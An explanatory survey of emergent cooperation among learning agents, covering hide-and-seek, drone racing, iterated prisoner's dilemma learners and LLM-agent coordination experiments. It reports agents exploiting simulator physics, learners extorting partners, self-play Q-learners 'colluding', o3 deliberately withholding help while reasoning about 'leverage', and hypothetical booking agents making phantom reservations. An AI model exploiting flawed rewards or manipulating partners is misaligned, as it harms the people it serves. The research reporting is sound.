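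The agents' advantage came partly from better aim and faster reactions. They hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a new opponent in about half the time people took. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

Some of the teamwork was also temporary. Midway through training, agents commonly followed a teammate that carried the flag, but they later mostly stopped. They defended their home base more towards the end. Behaviour that looks cooperative may just be a stage agents pass through before they find something that wins more often.

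### Competition as a source of new strategies

In hide-and-seek the reward is about as simple as a team reward can be. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, gave every hider +1 at each step when all hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and gave the seekers the opposite. The only other term was a penalty for straying too far from the play area. One to three agents on each side moved around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps, which they could grab and lock in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. No reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents went through six stages:

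| Side | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Running away and chasing | – |
| Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and locking them | 25 million |
| Seekers | Climbing over the walls with ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders | Dragging the ramps away and locking them first | 110 million |
| Seekers | "Surfing" on boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders | Locking every box before building | – |

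Each new strategy made the other side's old one useless, which gave that side a new problem to solve. The researchers expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy, but the seekers found another. Because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, a seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, hold on to the box and ride it over to the shelter. Other agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. The program allowed all these moves, just as the one in Tartu allowed driving round the end of the red-light line.

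The hiders also divided up their work. They often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter. When they had to lock boxes to stop seekers from surfing on them, teams of two locked 25% more than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains were well short of double or triple the output, partly because there were only three to nine boxes.

All six stages also appeared with just one hider and one seeker, as long as the rooms and walls varied. Teamwork made the strategies more efficient but was not necessary for them, so they are mainly evidence of what competition can produce.

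The training method did a lot to help the agents cope with the changing environment. During training, a separate network estimated how well each agent was doing, using information about the whole scene, including what walls hid from the agents. Without this full view, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past using ramps. Once trained, each agent acted only on what it could see and remember.

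### From past opponents to a league

Competition can also produce cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Among three of the soccer teams, A won or drew 60% of its matches with B, B won or drew 71% of its matches with C, and C won or drew 65% of its matches with A. To guard against such cycles, OpenAI had its Dota agents play 20% of their training games against past versions of themselves.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had a more elaborate league, which included "exploiters" whose task was to find the main agents' weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) adds that it played the full game without restrictions, unlike OpenAI Five. The best human players were still better than AlphaStar.

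AlphaStar differs from the other systems in two ways. It began by imitating human games, because StarCraft has so many possible actions that random play would almost never find a good strategy. It also played one against one. Its units coordinated well, but a single agent commanded them all, so there was no credit to divide between teammates.

In June 2026 researchers at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind applied league training to physical drones (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The drones weighed 220 grams and raced through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second. They competed against each other, but all benefit from avoiding crashes. In training, a learner raced its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise raced opponents from a fixed league of 20. Four of these had trained alone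 and ignored other drones, and sixteen had trained in groups. Training took 27 hours on one graphics card, while OpenAI Five had needed ten months and, at its peak, more than 1,500 graphics processors for the learning step alone.

The researchers examined the network that estimates future reward to see what the policy had learned. They held the opponents in place, varied one drone's position in the calculation and mapped how the estimate changed. The estimate dropped near the opponents and along the paths they were about to fly. The policy had learned to treat where a rival was heading as dangerous. The drones also learned to block rivals and to hold back when overtaking was unsafe.

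In simulation, league training reduced the crash rate from 78% for drones that had learned alone to 23%, averaged over races with one to eight drones. In four-drone races, it slowed laps by only 0.03 seconds. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, the league-trained drones completed on average 56% of the race. Drones that had trained together in groups of four also avoided each other almost perfectly, but this depended on flying with familiar partners.

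The real races were against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three drones, the drones completed 92% of the distance on average and Schaepper completed 58%. A drone finished ahead of him in every race, though he took second place once after two drones collided.

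Nine races against one person are limited evidence for calling the drones "superhuman". Forty-two cameras around the hall supplied the drones with every competitor's position and speed, while Schaepper flew by the video from his own drone. Their lap times from a flying start were almost equal, at 5.10 and 5.19 seconds. In solo time trials from a standing start, the policy's best time was about a second faster than his, and nearly all of that difference came from the first lap. Schaepper said that falling behind early forces a pilot to take more risks. The drones seem to have won more by starting faster and avoiding crashes than by flying faster. The league was meant to teach them to avoid crashes in traffic, so this still counts in favour of the method.

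### How much of the word "emergent" survives?

People supplied a lot in all of these experiments.

| System | Directly rewarded | Also supplied by people | Not directly rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Wins, gold, survival, damage to buildings | Team spirit, rules for buying items | Concentrating resources in the strongest heroes |
| Soccer | Goals, moving to the ball, moving the ball to the goal | Random partners | Spreading out, long passes |
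| Capture the Flag | Game events, with evolved weights | Random maps, opponents of similar skill | Following a teammate, waiting in the enemy base |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden or seeing hiders | Boxes, ramps, random rooms | Shelters, ramp use, surfing, division of labour |
| Drone racing | Progress, rank, keeping clear of others, not crashing | The league, simulated air currents | Anticipating rivals' paths, blocking |

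The drones are the weakest example of teamwork that nobody designed. Geles and colleagues write that self-play can produce safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints", but their reward includes a penalty for crashing and another for coming within 20 centimetres of a rival. Raising the second penalty makes the drones safer and slower. The designers therefore asked for collision avoidance, but not directly for anticipation. Two drones that approach each other at 10 metres per second cover those 20 centimetres between one command and the next, so a policy that waited for the penalty would react too late. The policy had to learn to act earlier, and no reward term specified how. But reinforcement learning normally teaches agents to act ahead of a future penalty, as when a car in Tartu brakes before a junction.

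To test whether teamwork depends on certain rewards, it is better to remove them and train again than to read the list of rewards. OpenAI did this with Dota, removing all the shaping rewards and leaving only the reward for winning or losing. The agents still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently and to coordinate their fights late in the game, although they learned much more slowly and played the opening less well. So shaping made OpenAI Five's training practical, but some of the agents' teamwork didn't depend on it.

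Designers can also overestimate their contribution. At one stage all five heroes moved as a group and fought whoever they met, so they missed the resources elsewhere on the map. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to areas and penalising them for leaving. A later comparison showed that this had made little difference.

In hide-and-seek, the environment shaped the agents' strategies more than anyone's instructions did. Only two of the six stages of strategy appeared when there was one agent on each side, starting positions were fixed and there were no walls. The reward did not include building shelters, but this behavior depended on people putting movable boxes in a varied world and giving the hiders time to use them.

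Undesigned teamwork is clearest when agents cooperate in a way their designers didn't expect. In a variant of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues scattered food around the middle of a room and rewarded three hiders for keeping two seekers from eating it. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders used their head start to push the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner. The third followed at a distance to leave its teammates a way out, then quickly brought a box to wall the seekers in. The researchers had supplied the boxes, the head start and a reason to work together, but the hiders learned the plan and the division of roles in training.

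## Why would agents that each seek their own reward cooperate?

The hiders in hide-and-seek shared one reward, and the racing drones all stood to lose from a crash. Cooperation is harder to explain in the prisoner's dilemma, because in a single round an agent gets more reward by defecting, whatever its partner does. But an agent that expects to meet the same partner again may lose more by defecting than it gains.

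### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Call the payoffs T for defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). Suppose two agents play round after round and both follow *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let δ be the discount factor, which can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. An agent that keeps cooperating collects

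R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the usual payoffs, the threshold is 2/4 = 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14, but at δ = 0.3 defecting is worth more, at 5.4 points compared with 4.3 for cooperating.

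Above the threshold, mutual cooperation is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, however large δ is, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that always defects. Cooperation also requires that the end of the game be uncertain. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that if the players know the number of rounds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

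### Why learners often miss it

Learning may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and a discount factor of 0.96. This is well above the threshold, which is again 1/2, so cooperation was an equilibrium. Yet ordinary learners, which treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, averaged −1.98 per round over 50 runs, close to the −2 that constant defection gives.

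*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a simple reason why agents learn to defect. In its version of the game, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Let r be the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the agent defects. Each extra cooperation then loses the agent c and brings back b × r, so cooperating more raises its reward only if r is above c/b. In Foerster and colleagues' game, c/b is 1/2. If a partner's two probabilities are random, as they may be before any learning, r exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight. Most partners therefore give a beginner no reason to cooperate, so it learns to defect, which gives the others no reason to cooperate either.

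Wolfe and Plotkin also found that differences in learning speed can lead agents to cooperate. They simulated 2,500 learners that all played each other in pairs. When every agent learned at the same rate, the whole population ended up defecting. When the rates varied widely around the same average, the population settled on a strategy that nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, agents quickly stopped forgiving defections. But in the varied population, enough slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point to make cooperating rewarding for the rest. The simulation used the exact change that would raise each agent's reward fastest, whereas most learners have to estimate it from noisy results.

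Identical learners can cooperate too, as Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the proof, two copies share one table of estimates and begin by always defecting. If the starting estimates are suitably optimistic, the estimate for defecting falls as poor results come in, until cooperating looks better. Both copies switch together because they share the table. They end up playing *Pavlov*, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and otherwise defects. (The paper calls this collusion because sellers that jointly keep prices high cooperate in the same sense.)

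The proof holds only when the discount factor is above (T − R)/(R − P). For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that threshold is 1, but discount factors are below 1. With these payoffs, defecting against a Pavlov player gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. Since later points count for less, defecting always gives a slightly higher total.

### Influencing how the other agent learns

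Foerster and colleagues' solution, called LOLA, was to make each agent take the other's learning into account. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given the other agent's current policy θ₂. A LOLA learner instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the step the other agent is about to take to increase its own reward V₂, and η sets the size of that step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner can change what the other agent learns by changing its own policy. For example, if the LOLA learner returns cooperation more reliably, the other agent's next step will be towards cooperating, which benefits them both. This favours *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move.

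Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 they would get by always cooperating, and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. A single agent also benefits from switching to LOLA. In one comparison, two ordinary learners got −1.99 each, but when a LOLA learner played an ordinary one, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the ordinary learner got −1.54.

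LOLA is designed to read the other agent's policy, and it did worse when it had to infer that policy from behaviour. In a game where agents cooperate by collecting mostly coins of their own colour, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour when they could read each other's policies, compared with 60% when they couldn't. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when both agents use LOLA, since each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

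An agent that can influence its partner's learning can also exploit it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that force an unfair split of the points. If x is the extortioner's average score and y the other player's, these strategies guarantee that

x − P = χ(y − P)

where χ is the extortion factor. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, one such strategy is:

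| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the extortioner's gain above 1 point is three times as large as the other player's. Both get 1 if the other player always defects, but if it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. A player that adapts to raise its own score therefore learns to cooperate fully, as it did in all ten of Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of χ = 5. It could refuse to cooperate, which would lower both scores, but this helps only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response. Extortion also works on people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played long sessions against what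 they knew were programs, and more than half of the extortion programs finished above the score for mutual cooperation.

If two extortioners both insist on a factor of 3, both equations hold only when each player scores 1, and either player would gain by cooperating more. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could observe a partner over many games and so see it learn. These agents learned to extort ordinary learners, but when two of them played each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation.

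When the whole group trained together, it had to include ordinary learners for cooperation to emerge. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other, because no agent could watch a partner learn and discover that its own actions affected what the partner learned. Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few learning steps ahead, but when they look many steps ahead, each tries to extort the other and both do badly.

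### Cooperation from not knowing the partner

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues got learners to cooperate without dividing them into two kinds. Their game had payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and lasted 100 rounds. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had. Each fixed strategy was a set of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

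The policy was a small recurrent network, which summarises the game so far in 128 numbers. Weis and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and a new method called Predictive Policy Improvement. The new method trains the network to predict how games unfold, then simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours actions that lead to more reward. Over 10 runs with different random seeds, both methods led the learners to cooperate with each other.

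To find out why, the researchers produced each step separately. They first trained agents only against the random fixed strategies. These agents learned to work out a partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best response. This is *in-context learning*, in which a network changes its behaviour based on what it has just seen, without any change to its weights.

The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which was easy to push towards cooperation because it adapted to its partner during the game. Extortioners trained with the new method scored about 0.9 points per round and those trained with A2C about 1.25, while mutual cooperation gives 1. When two extortioners played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more as the game went on. Training reinforced this change, and they became cooperative.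 In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once, as a learner adapts to its partner within a game and its weights change between games in ways that exploit how partners adapt.

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed either the partners with fixed strategies or the learners' uncertainty about whom they were playing. Learners that met only another learner ended in mutual defection. Learners that met the full mix of partners also defected if they received a description of the partner at the start, which was either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a signal that the partner was a learner. A learner with this information does not need to watch its partner and adapt, so its partner has nothing to exploit.

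This is strong evidence for the explanation in this game, but the cooperation may be fragile. Some pairs of A2C extortioners started to cooperate and later returned to defection. The fixed length of 100 rounds is also a concern, because agents that could count the rounds should defect throughout, by the argument from the last round. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as effectively endless for networks this small, but a more capable agent might detect the end and exploit it.

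Weis and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could also work in large language models, which already learn in context and train on very diverse data. Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce it by training agents with partners that differ in their prompts, fine-tuning or policies. VentureBeat wrongly reported that the experiment itself trained a language model. Language-model agents can at least influence each other's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), they steered their partners towards cooperation in some games and exploited them in others.

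But in-context learning alone doesn't make language models cooperate, and seeing more of a game's history can make them cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80, while Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated in both cases. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes this drop in cooperation larger. These results don't contradict those of Weis and colleagues, whose agents had trained in a mixed pool, but they make it unsafe to assume that language models will behave as those agents did.

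An earlier method, RUSP, also relied on uncertainty about the partner. Bowen Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek work at OpenAI, described it in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020). At the start of each training game, RUSP puts agents in random groups whose members share their rewards in random proportions. Each agent gets only noisy information about who shares with whom. In the tests, each agent receives only its own reward.

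In a prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance of ending after each round, ordinary learners always defected, while RUSP agents cooperated with each other and punished a partner that always defected. When three agents took turns playing, RUSP agents also tended to treat a new partner according to how it had treated others. This is weaker evidence that self-interest leads to cooperation, because training gave the agents a stake in each other's rewards, but they still behaved this way after that stake was removed.

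RUSP also produced teams. In the game Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents may choose a partner. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If only one chooses the other, the chooser loses 2 points and the chosen agent gets 1. Ordinary learners formed no teams and scored about 0, but RUSP agents formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the game. In Oasis, a simulated physical world with enough food for two of its three agents, two often ganged up on the third. In some versions, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths. Baker acknowledged that RUSP has limits. Learning to team up took millions of games, and teams that the designers had fixed in advance still did better.

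### Would a superintelligence trained alone cooperate?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers are not preparing AI for a world of other agents. They call training "solipsistic" when it treats the world as something that does not respond, with fixed data, fixed tests, and other agents as just patterns to predict. They imagine competing restaurant-booking systems in 2027 that learn to make phantom reservations, which restaurants respond to by overbooking. Every system meets its own objective, but people go without dinner while tables stand empty in supposedly full restaurants.

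In this argument, *cooperation* means the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition between individuals. A system could therefore cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma and still fail this standard, or defect in prisoner's dilemmas and still meet it.

Trivedi and colleagues call a policy *self-undermining* if further training raises its reward on past data but lowers its reward once other agents have responded to it. They prove that this happens when the policy exploits other agents' old habits and the others adapt in ways that reduce its reward by more than the direct gain. The proof is simple, since the total effect is just the direct gain plus the effect of the other agents' changes. It assumes that those changes harm the policy, but whether they do is the important question.

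An agent can be hurt or helped when others adapt to it. Weis and colleagues' frozen agent had learned the best responses to partners that never changed, and a new agent then learned to exploit that skill. But a player that adapts to a Press–Dyson extortioner raises the extortioner's score from 1 to 3.73, and a driver benefits when other drivers learn the same convention. Fixed partners were also essential in Weis and colleagues' mixed pool, so training with partners that don't adapt can help produce cooperation.

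One objection is that a superintelligence could predict how others will respond. Trivedi and colleagues answer that large deployments create unprecedented situations, that people react to predictions about them, and that responses can combine in too many ways to predict. Results from LOLA give some support to both sides, since predicting a partner's next learning step led to cooperation, but two LOLA learners also predicted each other wrongly. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor would lack legitimacy if the people affected could not contest its decisions. That is a good reason to limit such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would fail to cooperate.

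Another objection is that competition will weed out uncooperative systems. The reply is that competition can do this only through repeated dealings with identifiable partners, and AI systems can be anonymous or change after retraining. The condition on δ supports this reply. Retaliation has little effect on an agent that can defect and return under a new name, so δ is effectively close to 0 for that agent.

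Studies of language models support the paper's claim that greater capability will not bring cooperation by itself. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything, but some deliberately withheld help. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning.

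The same figures count against the stronger claim in the title. Both GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 were developed in the way that Trivedi and colleagues criticise, yet one of them cooperated in most cases. Developers' choices within that approach seem to have a large effect on whether a model cooperates. It is reasonable to conclude that cooperation needs its own training and tests with partners that adapt, but "unlikely" is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

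### What two players leave out

LOLA, extortion and the mixed pool all concern two-player games, where an agent can aim its retaliation at whoever defected. Cooperation is much harder to sustain this way in larger groups. Suppose each agent can put 1 point into a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally among the agents. With two agents, a contributor gets back 0.75 of its own point and gains another 0.75 whenever its partner contributes. It therefore at least breaks even if every three contributions it makes lead to one or more extra contributions from its partner. With 100 agents, each contribution is worth only 0.015 to any one agent, so a contributor would have to bring about 66 contributions from others to break even.

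Cooperation can still be an equilibrium in the larger group. If everyone stops contributing forever after one defection, the threshold for δ rises only from 1/3 to about 0.66. But to punish one defector, the other 99 agents would have to hurt each other too. A learner that experiments alone would find almost no sign that its contributions matter. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes the same difficulty, that an individual has very little control over the others, and adds that mistakes make it worse. Wolfe and Plotkin's population of 2,500 avoids the problem because its members play in pairs.

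Cooperation is also easy to recognise in the prisoner's dilemma, because there are only two actions and both players see what happened. Agents in larger systems may talk to each other, conceal what they do or leave. Talking could make cooperation easier and concealment could make it harder, so the two-player results do not show whether cooperation would be more or less common in larger systems.

A two-player game also has no outsiders, so everyone in it benefits when both players cooperate. In Oasis, which has three agents, cooperation between two of them kept the third away from the food.

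## Do language-model agents coordinate when nobody asks them to?

The agents that learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma did so over many training games, which changed their weights. Language-model agents usually meet after training and learn about each other only from the text they receive. In controlled experiments, they still readily settle on a shared choice, sometimes in groups of hundreds and with no reward for it. They are much less reliable at dividing up work, sharing information that only one of them has, and ending conflicts. A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another, and more capable models are not better at every one.

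Experiments like these can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a real incident, such as the one involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but they can't show how often agents coordinate in real use.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the *naming game* to test whether they would form conventions. A program picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. The points are only numbers in the prompt, and no training takes place. Each agent sees its own last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, so an agent has no reason to seek agreement beyond its current partner.

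Whole groups still ended up using one letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so by about round 15, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that happens to be more common matches more often, so its users keep it while users of other letters switch.

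Some letters won more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, but this was hardly coordination, since single agents already preferred A before they had played anyone. The bias is more surprising when single agents have no initial preference. Given Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third game it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it responded unevenly to the earlier games. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

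How firmly a group keeps its convention depends on the model. Flint Ashery and colleagues added dissenters, agents that always used the other letter. In Llama 3 groups, dissenters could overturn the weaker convention when they made up 2% of the agents, or one in a group of 48. Some Llama 2 groups switched only when 67% of the agents were dissenters. Llama 3.1 groups that began in full agreement on a weak convention abandoned it without any dissenters.

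Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that any of this was spontaneous, because language models have been trained on the research on such games and may be reproducing its results. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. They also objected that the simulation favoured letters that had already matched.

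In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that repeating a match does not explain agreement across a group. Different pairs match on different letters at first, and if they all stuck to those letters, the group would never agree. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The reply is good on group-wide agreement and the choice of letter, because an agent could not have found either in its training data. The willingness to match may still come from training on game theory, but that makes little difference to anyone who deploys such agents, since deployed models have been trained on the same research.

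The same group then studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every one of the 1,365 histories that an agent's memory can hold, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could practically run with real models. A lone GPT-4o agent was neutral between the words "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72% of the time, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Chance early choices can decide which word a small group settles on, but in a large group they average out, and a slight asymmetry in how the model responds to its history determines the result.

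Interaction can even reverse a preference. A lone Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing a single agent, or even ten, may therefore give the wrong idea of what a thousand copies will do.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents gained points for matching a partner. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) describes an experiment without that reward. Half of the agents start with one meaningless option and half with another. The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it what every other agent currently supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds. The standard prompt calls the other agents "your friends", which might encourage agreement, but the most advanced models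 behaved much the same with other wordings.

Nine of the ten models closely followed the same rule. Let m be the majority's lead, which is its share of the group minus the minority's share. An agent then picks the majority option with probability

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", differs between models. At β = 0 agents choose at random, and at a very high β they always join the majority.

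At a 60/40 split, m is 0.2. With β = 1.5, tanh(0.3) is 0.291, so the next agent picks the majority option 64.6% of the time. This is more than 60%, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, so the next agent picks the majority option 55.0% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink.

| Majority's current share | Chance of picking its option, β = 1.5 | Chance of picking its option, β = 0.5 |
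|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| 80% | 85.8% | 64.6% |
| 93% | 93.0% | 70.3% |
| 97% | 94.4% | 71.9% |

A small lead m tends to grow only if β is above 1, because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small. But β = 1.5 isn't enough for full agreement in a large group, because the majority stops growing at about 93% and the remaining agents have to join it by chance. That happens soon in a group of 20, where 7% is one or two agents. In a group of 1,000, about 70 agents would all have to hold the majority opinion at the same moment. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that N agents reach full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is 1.5 for 20 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

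For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a size beyond which its groups practically never agree. The estimated limits are about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Models that scored higher on standard tests generally had higher limits, although GPT-4o's was much lower than that of the older GPT-4 Turbo. The two highest figures come from few simulations, and the timing of agreement among 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the limits for current agents are unknown.

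The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against the majority when the majority's lead was small. Yet when the researchers showed it a list of letters and asked which was the most frequent, it was right at least 95% of the time unless the two letters were almost equally common. So an agent can recognize what the majority wants and still not go along with it.

De Marzo's experiments found limits on group size, but in the naming game 200 agents agreed as easily as 24. This is probably because an agent in the naming game sees five past games however large the group is, while De Marzo's agents had to read a list that grew with the group. News reports compared the limits with the 150 to 300 people thought to make up a stable human social network, but keeping up relationships involves more than reading a list of letters. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing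 Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Dividing up the work

Complex tasks usually require agents to do different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on this with much newer Claude models, including several from the Sonnet and Opus lines and the more capable Mythos line.

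In one experiment, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They were given the same prompt, which asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. This *swarm*, a large group of interacting agents, found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently found 21.

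The difference is much less impressive given the unequal test conditions. The swarm used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. It could also search anywhere, while each independent agent had to search an assigned part of the code. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the core directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally effective per token. The two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common, and the independent agents caught 9 that the swarm missed. A proper comparison would give independent agents the same budget and freedom to choose where to look, but Anthropic reports no such test.

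The 45 agents in the swarm divided some of the work without being told to. They all started with the same instructions, but they built tools for themselves and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and can tell each other what to look for. That seems plausible, but searching for flaws tolerates mistakes, because one agent's miss does not spoil another's work.

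Agents that depended on each other did much worse, even when Anthropic told them to cooperate. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. They proposed changes to the shared code as *pull requests*, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds unsuitable for people.

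In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Mythos Preview had found far more flaws than Opus 4.8 in the bug search, yet in the game project its agents mostly avoided each other's files, just as Opus 4.8's did.

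Little changed when prompts assigned the agents roles, or made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take its orders. A commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), argues that this CEO had no real control. For example, it could not cancel another agent's work or manage a budget. The result is therefore weak evidence against central direction in general.

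Identical agents have particular trouble dividing up work because they tend to choose the same part of it. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch of the code named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

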